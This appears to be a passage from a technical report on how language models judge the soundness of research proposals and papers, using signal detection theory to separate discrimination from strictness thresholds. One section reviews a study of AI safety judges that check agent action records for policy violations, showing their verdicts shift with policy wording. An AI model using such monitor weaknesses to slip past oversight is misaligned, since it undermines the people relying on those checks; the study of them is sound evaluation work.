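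The two prompts trade one kind of error for the other, and the mix determines how often each kind can occur. If π is the share of the pool that is flawed, the share of wrong verdicts is

$$\text{error share} = \pi \times \text{false-approval rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-rejection rate}$$

On the full benchmark, switching to the aggressive prompt lowers the average false-approval rate by 54.1 points (from 74.0% to 19.9%) and raises the average false-rejection rate by 55.7 points (from 8.2% to 63.9%). The prompts make equally many errors when the gain on flawed work matches the loss on sound work:

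$$54.1\,\pi = 55.7\,(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx 0.51$$

The standard prompt makes fewer errors when less than about half of the pool is flawed, and the aggressive prompt makes fewer above that break-even point. The benchmark is below it, with 42% flawed, and the experts' set is above it, with 74%. Measuring the error rates against the expert labels moves the break-even point only slightly, to 54%.

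The next table gives the expected number of wrong verdicts per 100 proposals, assuming the average rates do not change with the mix of proposals. The last two columns are for programs that do not read the proposals.

| Flawed proposals per 100 | Standard prompt | Aggressive prompt | Approve everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 55 | 20 | 80 |
| 42 | 36 | 45 | 42 | 58 |
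| 50 | 41 | 42 | 50 | 50 |
| 74 | 57 | 31 | 74 | 26 |
| 90 | 67 | 24 | 90 | 10 |

Asking an average model under one of the two prompts is more accurate than either approving or rejecting everything only if between about 24 and 64 of every 100 proposals are flawed. When flawed work is rare, approving everything is about as accurate as using the standard prompt, and when it is common, rejecting everything is more accurate than using the aggressive prompt. On the experts' own 327 proposals, the aggressive prompt cuts the average model's errors from about 164 to 94, but rejecting all 327 would produce 86.

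Rejecting everything is useless because it finds no ideas worth testing. The table treats both errors as equally bad, and a laboratory that loses more from one of them would have a different break-even point. The laboratory also needs to estimate what share of its own ideas is flawed, because the benchmark's 42% may not apply to them. That share may be much higher for an automated research agent that produces hundreds of hasty ideas, and lower for a group that sends only its favourite plans for a last check.

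### Could the false rejections be correct?

Some of the rejections counted as false may have been correct, either because the reviewers were too generous or because the short extracts left out information that a strict evaluation requires.

Generous labels seem unlikely to be the main cause, because the models reject papers that ICLR selected for a talk or other distinction almost as often as sound papers in general (61.3% against 63.8%). The difference is largest for Qwen3.5-27B, which rejects 59.6% of the distinguished papers and 67.6% of sound papers in general. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates are 26.9% and 33.6%. GPT-4o rejects a slightly higher share of the distinguished papers than of sound papers in general, and GPT-5.4 rejects all the distinguished papers. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report for each model are consistent with a group of about 99 distinguished papers.

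The evidence from the experts' verdicts is more mixed. Of the 119 proposals in their set that ICLR labelled sound, the average model rejects about 87 under the aggressive prompt. For about 41 of these apparent false rejections, nearly half, the expert also considered the proposal flawed. This is weak support for the models, because the experts considered 42% of all 119 proposals flawed, so random rejections would have agreed with them almost as often.

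The strongest evidence comes from the 69 proposals that both ICLR and the expert considered sound. The average model rejects 8% of these under the standard prompt and 67% under the aggressive one. Under the aggressive prompt, LLaMA, the most lenient model, rejects more than a quarter of them, Gemini 3 Flash rejects 45%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects 94%. Generous labels may inflate the false-rejection rate somewhat, but they can't be the main reason for it.

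The objection about missing detail is harder to dismiss. For each experiment, the extraction format has one field each for the goal, method and metrics. The instructions for the method field cover datasets, models, baselines and setup, but not the number of repeated runs, the statistical tests, or how much tuning each method receives, although a careful paper would report all of these. GPT-5.4's evaluation of MUTUD, the speech-processing proposal, listed several such details as missing, but added that "these omissions are common in summaries" and approved the plan. The aggressive prompt rules out that allowance, so the evaluator may penalise a proposal for details missing from the extraction rather than for flaws in the research.

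Yet the experts read the same short texts and approved 86 of the 327 proposals. Under the aggressive prompt the average model approves about 64, so the models are not much stricter overall than the experts, but they choose different proposals. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, approves 91, slightly more than the experts did, and only 45 of those are among the experts' 86. Picking 91 at random would have matched about 24. The short texts don't easily explain why Gemini rejects 41 proposals that an expert approved and approves 46 that an expert did not, though they might explain why a judge approves few proposals overall.

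The comparison is also flawed because the experts probably filled some gaps from experience, such as by assuming that a competent group would repeat its runs. People who had to count every gap against a plan might have passed far fewer than 86. A better test would give the models each paper's complete methods section, still without results, under both prompts. If GPT-5.4 then approved sound work under the aggressive prompt, the missing detail would be the likely cause of its blanket rejections.

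### Evidence from later models

The twelve models range from GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released in early 2026. Ho and colleagues have not added newer models, so the error rates above may not hold for those that laboratories use now.

A related benchmark does cover some of them. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers, adding a single methodological fault to each, such as tuning one method more than its rival. The proposals are about 1,050 words long, longer than those in SoundnessBench, and the typical rewrite changes only 2% of the text. The model under test sees both versions twice, in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it picks the sounder one both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

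Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on 43% of the 1,858 pairs in this test, and its successor Claude Opus 5 on 77.9%. Opus 5's advantage nearly disappears when models score each version separately. That setting is closer to real screening, where a system usually has one proposal to judge and no second version to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each version from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that approved about three quarters of the flawed proposals in SoundnessBench, did so in 67.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

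These scores don't measure whether Opus 5 is lenient or strict. It could give every proposal more than 80 points, flawed or not, and still rank the pairs correctly. Some pairs are debatable, since human reviewers' verdicts suggest that only about 86% contain a real and consequential flaw. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a panel of models had found easy, so the scores are lower than they would be on an unfiltered set.

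They also found that, on a harder set of 896 pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt included a hint that one of the two designs was flawed. The hint was true for every pair, but for a single proposal it would be true only some of the time, and a model that relied on it might reject sound work, as it does under the aggressive prompt.

Newer models' judgments still shift with the wording of their instructions, at least on an easier task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and other settings for judging whether answers were accurate. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and accuracy varied little between designs, but the kind of mistake they made varied a great deal. The leniency rate, which appears to be the share of errors that are wrong approvals, was 81.3% with a basic prompt and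 52.4% with a long, detailed one. On one subset of the answers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had a leniency rate of 0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 100%. In SoundnessBench, the Gemini models' errors under the standard prompt are also almost all wrong approvals, while GPT-5.4's are split about evenly between wrong approvals and wrong rejections. OpenAI's models are not all so balanced, since GPT-4o approved 94.5% of the flawed proposals.

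## Does a stricter prompt improve judgement or only move the threshold?

A model that rejects more proposals under the aggressive prompt may have become better or worse at recognising flaws, or it may only require more evidence before approving a proposal. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities. It comes from research on perception, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any area of psychology in which someone must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Sound and flawed proposals can be treated as the two kinds of stimulus.

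### Two overlapping distributions and a cut-off

Suppose an evaluator gives every proposal a hidden score for how good it looks and approves those above a cut-off. Sound proposals score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap because some sound plans look careless and some flawed ones look polished. Raising the cut-off therefore rejects more of both. To reject more flawed proposals without losing sound ones, the evaluator needs scores that overlap less.

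We can't observe the scores or the cut-off directly, but we can estimate them from two approval rates if we assume that both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. The simplest version of the theory, taught in WISE's *Signal Detection* tutorial, makes this assumption. We measure scores in units of that spread, one standard deviation, with the flawed proposals centred at 0, the sound ones centred at d′, and the cut-off at t.

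The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, with a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If H is the approval rate for sound work and F the approval rate for flawed work, then

$$z(H) = d' - t, \qquad z(F) = -t$$

and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right] = t - \tfrac{1}{2}d'$$

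d′ is the distance between the two centres, and c is the distance of the cut-off from their midpoint. c is negative for a lenient evaluator and positive for a strict one. When c = 0, the false-approval and false-rejection rates are equal.

The invented lenient evaluator from earlier approves 90% of sound proposals and 50% of flawed ones, so its d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and its c is −0.64. The strict one approves 50% and 10%, so its d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 and its c is +0.64.

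Given one sound and one flawed proposal, an evaluator with a d′ of 0 would score the sound one higher half of the time, and an evaluator with a d′ of 1 would do so 76% of the time.

### d′ and c for the twelve models

Ho and colleagues reported recalls but not the d′ and c values below, which are calculated from those recalls.

Under the standard prompt, the mean approval rates are 91.8% for sound proposals and 74.0% for flawed ones. The z values are 1.39 and 0.64, so d′ is about 0.75 and c is about −1.02. Under the aggressive prompt, the rates are 36.2% and 19.9%. The z values are −0.35 and −0.85, so d′ is about 0.49 and c is about +0.60. The threshold moves by about 1.6 standard deviations, and d′ falls by about 0.25.

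| Model | d′, standard | d′, aggressive | c, standard | c, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.44 | −2.28 | −0.49 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1.05 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.53 | −1.08 | +0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.69 | 0.74 | −0.97 | +1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.46 | −1.94 | +0.90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.74 | no value | −0.35 | no value |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.04 | no value | −0.14 | no value |
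| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.06 | 0.75 | −1.62 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.22 | 0.98 | −1.46 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.12 | 0.87 | −1.20 | +0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.30 | 0.70 | −0.98 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.33 | 1.01 | −1.24 | +0.08 |
| *From the mean rates* | *0.75* | *0.49* | *−1.02* | *+0.60* |

The aggressive prompt raises the threshold by more than 1 in all ten models that have values under both prompts. To two decimal places, it raises d′ only for Qwen3.5-122B, and that gain of 0.05 is too small to mean anything. For seven models, it seems to lower d′ by 0.2 to 0.6. So the benchmark provides no evidence that strictness helps a model tell sound proposals from flawed ones, and the aggressive prompt mostly moves the threshold.

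Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher Macro F1 under the aggressive prompt because its threshold moved from very lenient to almost neutral, even though its d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01. GPT-5.4 had the best Macro F1 under the standard prompt because its threshold was close to neutral, although five models had a higher d′. When the aggressive prompt gives Opus a similar threshold, the two models have about the same d′ (1.01 and 1.04).

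Under the standard prompt, Kimi-Linear-48B approves 84.6% of the sound proposals and 86.2% of the flawed ones. Its d′ is therefore about zero, and no choice of threshold could make it a useful evaluator.

LLaMA's d′ barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.44, but the first figure is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.22, because LLaMA rejected only about 4 sound proposals and 9 flawed ones under the standard prompt.

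GPT-5.4 has no d′ value under the aggressive prompt because it approved nothing. A normal curve never ends, so only an infinitely high cut-off would reject every proposal. This makes both z(H) and z(F) minus infinity, and their difference is undefined. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding half an approval to each class and one proposal to its total. GPT-5.4's approval rates would then be 0.5/642 and 0.5/459, giving a d′ of −0.10, but that number reflects only the different sizes of the two classes. GPT-5.4-mini approved a single sound proposal, and the same correction gives it a d′ of +0.24. Because one verdict among 1,099 can make that much difference, nobody can measure how well either model discriminates under this prompt.

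### Why averaged rates mislead

The last row of the table does not describe any actual evaluator. Suppose two evaluators both have a d′ of 1. The lenient one approves 97.7% of sound work and 84.1% of flawed work (c = −1.5), and the strict one approves 15.9% of sound work and 2.3% of flawed work (c = +1.5). Their average rates are 56.8% and 43.2%, which give a d′ of only 0.34. Averaging makes two fairly good evaluators look like one poor one because z changes fastest near 0% and 100%.

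The same thing happens here to a lesser degree. Under the standard prompt, the average of the twelve models' own d′ values is 0.86, compared with 0.75 when d′ is calculated from the mean rates. For the ten models with a value under both prompts, the average d′ still falls, from 0.85 to 0.64, but this excludes the two models whose verdicts changed most.

### Can d′ fall although judgement stays the same?

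Opus's d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01 (the standard error of the fall is about 0.14), and Claude Sonnet's fell by more, well beyond chance. But neither fall proves that the aggressive prompt made the model a worse judge, because the formula for d′ assumes that scores for sound and flawed proposals are equally spread out.

Suppose instead that the flawed proposals vary more. Some look bad at once, like the plan to replace ReLU with the absolute value, while others look as good as sound work, like FreeLM. Keep the spread of the flawed scores as the unit, and let σ be the spread of the sound ones and μ the distance between the centres. Then

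$$z(H) = \frac{\mu - t}{\sigma}, \qquad z(F) = -t, \qquad z(H) - z(F) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma} + \left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - 1\right) z(F)$$

If σ is 1, the last term disappears and the threshold has no effect on d′. If σ is less than 1, raising the threshold lowers z(F), and d′ falls with it even though the scores have not changed. With σ = 0.78 and μ = 0.92, two fixed distributions reproduce both of Opus's results exactly. The same explanation fits the other six models whose d′ fell clearly, if the scores of flawed proposals spread 9% to 31% more widely than those of sound ones.

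Unequal spreads are common in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer thousands of factual questions and scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The scores for right and wrong answers had unequal spreads in all 42 conditions he tested. Scores for right answers varied more, but unequal spreads would explain Opus's results only if scores for flawed proposals varied more. His experiment therefore supports the general caution about unequal spreads but not this explanation.

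The decline in judgement could also be real. The aggressive prompt penalises missing detail, so if the extraction dropped detail from sound and flawed papers alike, the penalty would add noise to the verdicts. Two approval rates per prompt can't distinguish this from unequal spreads in the scores of sound and flawed papers, because two fixed distributions can fit almost any two pairs of rates. The data therefore show a large rise in the threshold but not whether judgement became slightly worse.

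### An earlier repair makes a checker more lenient

Ho and colleagues changed the role, the default verdict and the rule on missing information all at once. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on mathematics. They used ProcessBench, a collection of problems with step-by-step solutions checked by human annotators. The model had to say whether a solution was correct and, if not, where the first error was. The test set contained 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions, matched by source. The main measure was the false-alarm rate (a false-rejection rate in this report's terms), the share of correct solutions in which the model reported an error.

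The first step was to check which models respond to explicit instructions. The lenient instruction told the model that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for a baseless report than for a missed error. This instruction lowered the false-alarm rate by 13.9 points in Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 in Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-35B's rate fell by 1.8 points, which could have been chance, but a strict instruction raised it by 12.3 points. Two Gemma models responded to none of the instructions, and the main study left them out. These tests covered only correct solutions, so they can't show whether the instructions also changed how many real errors the models caught.

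The main experiment kept the instructions the same and changed what came before them. The researchers began the model's context with a finished exchange about a different problem, in which the model had checked a solution and then, on request, produced a corrected version. The new task came next, with the same wording as in trials without the exchange. Comparison trials used an equally long exchange in which the model only restated a problem. The researchers ran every condition with five wordings of the request on each of three models, for 15 combinations.

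The earlier repair reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the restatement exchange. To see whether this was better judgement or greater leniency, the researchers also measured how often the models caught errors in the faulty solutions, this time compared with trials that had no earlier exchange. The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The change in d′ was not significant in any.

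That contrast is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The standard error of a change in d′ is exactly twice that of a change in c, because c is half of a sum and d′ is a full difference. An effect on discrimination must therefore be twice as large to be detected. The estimates of d′ also rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. The experiment rules out a large gain in discrimination, but there may be a small one.

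Mazaheri and Mazaheri treat an error as the signal, so their H is the share of faulty solutions that the model flags and their F is the share of correct solutions that it flags. Compared with treating approval as the positive response, this leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, since z(1 − p) = −z(p), so a higher c in their figures means more leniency. Ministral accepts only 30.9% of the correct solutions and 3.1% of the faulty ones. With approval as the positive response again, this gives a d′ of 1.37 and a strict c of +1.18. After an earlier repair, it accepts 37.4% of the correct solutions and 4.3% of the faulty ones, so d′ is 1.40 and c is +1.02.

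Becoming more lenient improved such a strict checker. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, rose in all 15 combinations and significantly in 6. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 plainly wrong and only 8 defensible on a stricter reading. In one of the 41, Ministral's output described a multiplication as correct but flagged the step anyway. Opus, by contrast, started out very lenient and raised its Macro F1 by becoming stricter. Both scores rose because the threshold moved closer to neutral, and the same move would hurt an evaluator that started on the other side of it.

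It is less clear why an earlier repair has this effect. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by a further 4 to 6 points when the earlier exchange contained a real error and a real correction, although other research suggested that a model would report more errors after reporting one. The two Qwen models showed no such consistent difference, and different parts of the exchange mattered for different models.

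Some instructions did change d′. In a side experiment, the researchers added one sentence about what would happen after the check, for example that the model would have to correct the solution itself. For the Qwen models, d′ changed significantly in 13 of these comparisons and fell in all 13. The only significant gain came from Ministral, when it was told that it would repair the solution immediately whatever its verdict. So an instruction that seems likely to encourage care may instead reduce discrimination.

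In the main study, the models answered without a reasoning stage. When the researchers turned reasoning on for the two Qwen models, the false-alarm rates with no earlier exchange fell from 18.5% to 6.3% and from 23.2% to 5.9%. An earlier repair still cut these lower rates by about a fifth. The threshold shifted significantly in both models, while d′ barely changed (−0.005 and +0.007). Balanced accuracy no longer rose significantly, perhaps because few false alarms were left to remove.

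The experiment covers three fairly small open-weight models and one kind of task, in which each solution is definitely right or wrong. An earlier repair slightly increased false alarms in one of the excluded Gemma models. Research proposals are also harder to judge than worked solutions, so these effects may differ in size there.

### Other studies in which the threshold moved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same pattern when they changed the material that came with the work. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements and reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. When the reviews did not name their restaurants, false rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, even though d′, which measures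 how well the models told good recommendations from bad, rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The threshold for approval became stricter, with c rising from +0.94 to +1.58 (taking approval as the positive response).

The d′ values are less reliable than the threshold shift. The models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors, so the z-score of the hit rate is again near infinity, and its value depends on the correction for extreme rates. Each figure comes from about 285 judgements of faulty recommendations. With ten times as many judgements and every error caught, the last d′ would have been about 3.3 instead of 2.68. The study can show that the models did not start to miss obvious errors, but the errors were too easy to catch for it to reveal an improvement.

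The closest parallel to SoundnessBench's two prompts comes from AI safety. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written policy. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. Under the strict version, which uses phrases such as "must not", the judge should answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient version, the judge should look for clear and significant violations and lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

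Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Across five models and 1,000 pairs of verdicts, 516 changed, 515 of them from "unsafe" to "safe". This is what we would expect if the lenient policy only moved the threshold. If it had made the models weigh the evidence differently, more records should have moved the other way.

A moving threshold should also affect borderline cases most. Weng and colleagues could check this because human annotators had labelled the records under both a strict and a lenient standard. A record counted as clear if its two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed.

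| Model | Clear records that changed | Ambiguous records that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |

Verdicts changed more often on ambiguous records than on clear ones in all four models, although each row includes only 50 ambiguous records and the difference for Claude Haiku could easily be chance. The changes on clear records are more worrying because a clear record has the same right answer under either standard, so if its verdict changed, one of the two verdicts was wrong. DeepSeek's verdict changed on about two thirds of the clear records. The change of wording moved the threshold far beyond the cases where reasonable strict and lenient readers would disagree.

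### What would show a real gain in discrimination

The simplest evidence of better judgement would be a prompt that raises recall on either sound or flawed proposals without lowering it on the other. This test needs no assumption about bell curves. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has this kind of advantage over Qwen3.5-122B, approving more of the sound proposals (94.8% against 90.6%) and rejecting more of the flawed ones (37.2% against 26.6%). Switching to the aggressive prompt doesn't improve any of the twelve models in this way.

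When one recall rises and the other falls, a fair comparison needs more than one threshold per prompt. Confidence scores can supply these because, as Cacioli explains, each confidence level acts as an extra cut-off. In SoundnessBench, the two verdicts and five confidence levels form a ten-step scale from a confident "low" to a confident "high", with nine possible cut-offs. Plotting H against F at each cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each prompt. The aggressive prompt has improved discrimination if its curve lies above the other, but has only moved the threshold if the two curves coincide. The area under each curve summarises discrimination without assuming equal spreads.

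The same comparison can be made by counting. Under the aggressive prompt, a model with the average rates approves about 323 proposals, of which 232 are sound. One could take the 323 proposals that the model rates highest under the standard prompt and count how many are sound. If 232 or more are, a higher cut-off does at least as well as the aggressive prompt. The test would not work for a model that gives nearly every proposal the same confidence, because its ranking would be mostly ties.

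Even when the curve improves, the verdicts still need checking. Cacioli raised the sampling temperature and found that the area under the curve increased while the models got fewer answers right. The higher temperature had changed both the answers and the spread of the scores without making the models more knowledgeable.

Any gain should also hold when the prompt is reworded. Weng and colleagues tested rewrites of a policy that annotators had certified as equivalent to the original. Moving the exceptions to the front still changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the original did. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, more detailed prompts made judges stricter without making them noticeably more accurate. A comparison of one strict prompt with one standard prompt may therefore reflect the wording of those two prompts rather than their strictness. Testing several versions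 of each would guard against this, with the threshold chosen on one set of proposals and tested on another.

An evaluator would need a d′ of about 2.6, roughly twice the best value in the table, to reach 90% recall on both classes. The twelve researchers who judged 327 of the proposals also fell short. Measured against the ICLR labels, they approved 58% of the sound proposals and 8% of the flawed ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about +0.6. On the same proposals, the models' average approval rates under the aggressive prompt imply the same strictness but a d′ of only 0.38. Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard prompt comes closest to the researchers, with a d′ of 1.33 on these proposals, and the remaining gap is small enough to be chance.

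## How models score finished papers and miss planted errors

A finished paper contains the results, proofs and full account of the methods that a short proposal lacks, so missing detail is a much weaker excuse for misjudging it. Researchers have tested models on finished papers either by comparing the overall score in a model's review with human reviewers' scores, or by planting an error in the paper and checking whether the model's review mentions it.

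Inflating a score and missing an error are separate faults. A model may accurately describe a fatal error among the weaknesses and still give the paper 8 out of 10. It may also give a bad paper the 3 it deserves because the idea looks unoriginal, without noticing that the statistics are wrong. The first review would mislead an editor who reads only the score. The second would lead the editor to the right decision but leave the authors unaware of the statistical error.

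### High scores in a narrow band

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had twelve models review 898 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. For each model, they averaged the difference between its rating and the mean human rating, both on a ten-point scale. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous, rating papers higher than the human reviewers did by 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022. Most of the other models were also more generous than the human reviewers, but GPT-5.4 rated papers about half a point lower than they did at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower at all three conferences. Llama-3.3-70B was also the most lenient model in SoundnessBench under the standard prompt, and GPT-5.4 was the least lenient.

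Li and colleagues conclude that models overrate weaker submissions in particular. The averages in their results section, broken down by conference and research area, can't establish this, because they would be the same if a model added the same amount to every paper's rating. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, whose earlier analysis of more than 1,400 papers found that models overrated weaker papers and were closer to human reviewers on stronger ones.

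A small average gap can also hide large disagreements. On ICLR 2025 neuroscience papers, several models had a small average gap, but their ratings of individual papers ranged from about 2 points below the human mean to 4 points above it.

Li and colleagues treat a score of 8 or higher as acceptance-level, and the share of papers that each model scored this high shows the effect on decisions more clearly. For ICLR papers, the models had to choose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Llama-3.3-70B gave 97.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8 or a 10, and GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them either score. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about a quarter of the papers were ones ICLR had rejected. Even if all of Llama's lower scores went to rejected papers, it must have given at least about 89% of the rejected papers an 8 or a 10. With the same cut-off, GPT-5.4-mini would reject every paper, including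 those that ICLR had chosen for a talk. These figures are not quite false-approval and false-rejection rates, because conferences also reject sound papers for being unoriginal or unimportant.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, compared how two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, scored weak and strong papers. The audit used 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, a conference too recent to appear in either model's training data. Of these, 150 were divided equally into three groups by their average scores from human reviewers: clear rejections (3.4), borderline papers (5.4) and clear acceptances (6.8). When the models read only the text, their average scores for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2. With the figures included, Pixtral's averages ranged from 7.1 to 7.3 and Qwen's from 7.5 to 8.1.

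The models therefore overrated the clear rejections by more than 3.5 points and the clear acceptances by only a few tenths, at least when they read the text alone. Some of this contrast comes from how Alharbi formed the groups. A paper can land among the clear rejections partly because it drew unusually harsh reviewers, so a fresh panel of humans would probably have given that group somewhat more than 3.4. Clear acceptances can likewise reflect unusually lenient reviewers, so a fresh panel would probably have given them somewhat less than 6.8. But it is very unlikely that a fresh panel would have narrowed the gap between the groups from 3.4 points to 0.2.

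### Why moving the cut-off does not repair compressed scores

A higher pass mark corrects for a model that adds the same amount to every score, but compressed scores are harder to correct. Suppose a model's scores average 7.0 for flawed papers and 7.2 for sound ones, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented, though the averages resemble Alharbi's.

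| Cut-off for approval | Flawed papers approved | Sound papers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 98% | 99% |
| 7.1 | 42% | 58% |
| 7.5 | 16% | 27% |
| 8.0 | 2% | 5% |

A cut-off of 6 might work well for human scores, but with model scores it approves almost every paper. Raising the cut-off rejects more flawed papers but rejects sound ones nearly as fast, because d′, the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, is only 0.4.

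The narrow range becomes a problem when scores vary more for other reasons than they do with quality. A cut-off of 7.1 would work perfectly for a model that gave exactly 7.0 to every flawed paper and 7.2 to every sound one. But in Alharbi's audit, adding the figures raised Qwen's average scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, several times the difference between its text-only averages for the best and worst papers. A cut-off chosen for text-only reviews would therefore fail for reviews that included the figures.

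Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor, reading each manuscript with a pair of reviews and deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions agreed with ICLR's for 60.6% of the pairs. A rule that accepted every manuscript with a mean score of at least 6 agreed equally often. Since the average scores were above 7 in every group, this rule probably accepted nearly all the manuscripts. Accepting all 165 would give 60.6% agreement if ICLR had accepted 100 of them, which is plausible for this sample. The editor's written assessments may have been useful to authors, but its decisions were no better than the rule's.

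### Alharbi's 145 errors and a one-sentence instruction

For the second part of the audit, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts. Each error contradicted something left unchanged elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. One edit changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the introduction but left the original number in the results. Another replaced a statement that the training and test data did not overlap with one that they were the same. Others reversed a trend or misdescribed a figure. A review earned credit only if it identified both the location and the nature of the error.

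When asked for an ordinary review, the two models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence instructing them to cross-check the numbers, the figures and the references to them raised this to 22.2%. Detection rates varied widely by type of error. With the text alone and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral caught 67% of the errors in statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of the altered numbers. Qwen caught 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model caught any reversed trends. Both models were more than a year old when the audit appeared, so newer ones may find more errors, as the gains of Claude Opus 5 in *Tampered ML* suggest.

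Including the figures raised the scores but lowered the detection rate. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen found 11% of the errors from the text alone and 6% with the figures. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had not received, so a comment about a figure is poor evidence that the model examined it.

The published results do not show whether the extra sentence improved the models' judgement or only made them more likely to criticise any passage. Alharbi used the sentence only on manuscripts with planted errors. The models also reviewed clean manuscripts under the ordinary prompt, but Alharbi used those reviews to compare scores and did not count false alarms in them. Suppose, for illustration, that the models criticised 5% of the same passages in their original, correct form under the ordinary prompt and 11% with the extra sentence. The rise in detection from 12.1% to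 22.2% would then leave d′ unchanged at about 0.5. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, d′ would have risen to about 0.9.

### FLAWS: errors that break a paper's main claims

FLAWS, the benchmark by Xi and colleagues, plants errors meant to invalidate a paper's argument. The researchers started with 623 papers that ICML accepted in 2025. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined it. The researchers then used the same models to discard errors that were invalid or too obvious.

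In the last filter, the researchers gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had written the error, told it that someone had broken one of the paper's claims, and asked it to find the error. They discarded any error it found. They then removed papers that would not compile and kept one error per paper, which left 713 paper-error pairs. Human checkers examined 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's to be real scientific errors.

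The models received each paper as a PDF and returned up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. They succeeded if any of these passages matched the planted error. The first three columns below give success rates as more passages are counted. The last column is the third divided by the fourth, which gives the number of papers solved per 100 passages flagged.

| Model | First passage only | First three | Up to ten | Passages flagged per paper | Papers solved per 100 passages |
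|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 | 5.2 |

GPT 5 found the planted error in about twice as many papers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also flagged more than twice as many passages. When only the first three passages count, its lead shrinks from 19.3 points to 3.5. Much of the ranking therefore reflects how many passages each model flagged. GPT 5 still deserves some credit, because later guesses are usually weaker than first ones, yet its longer list barely lowered its success rate per passage.

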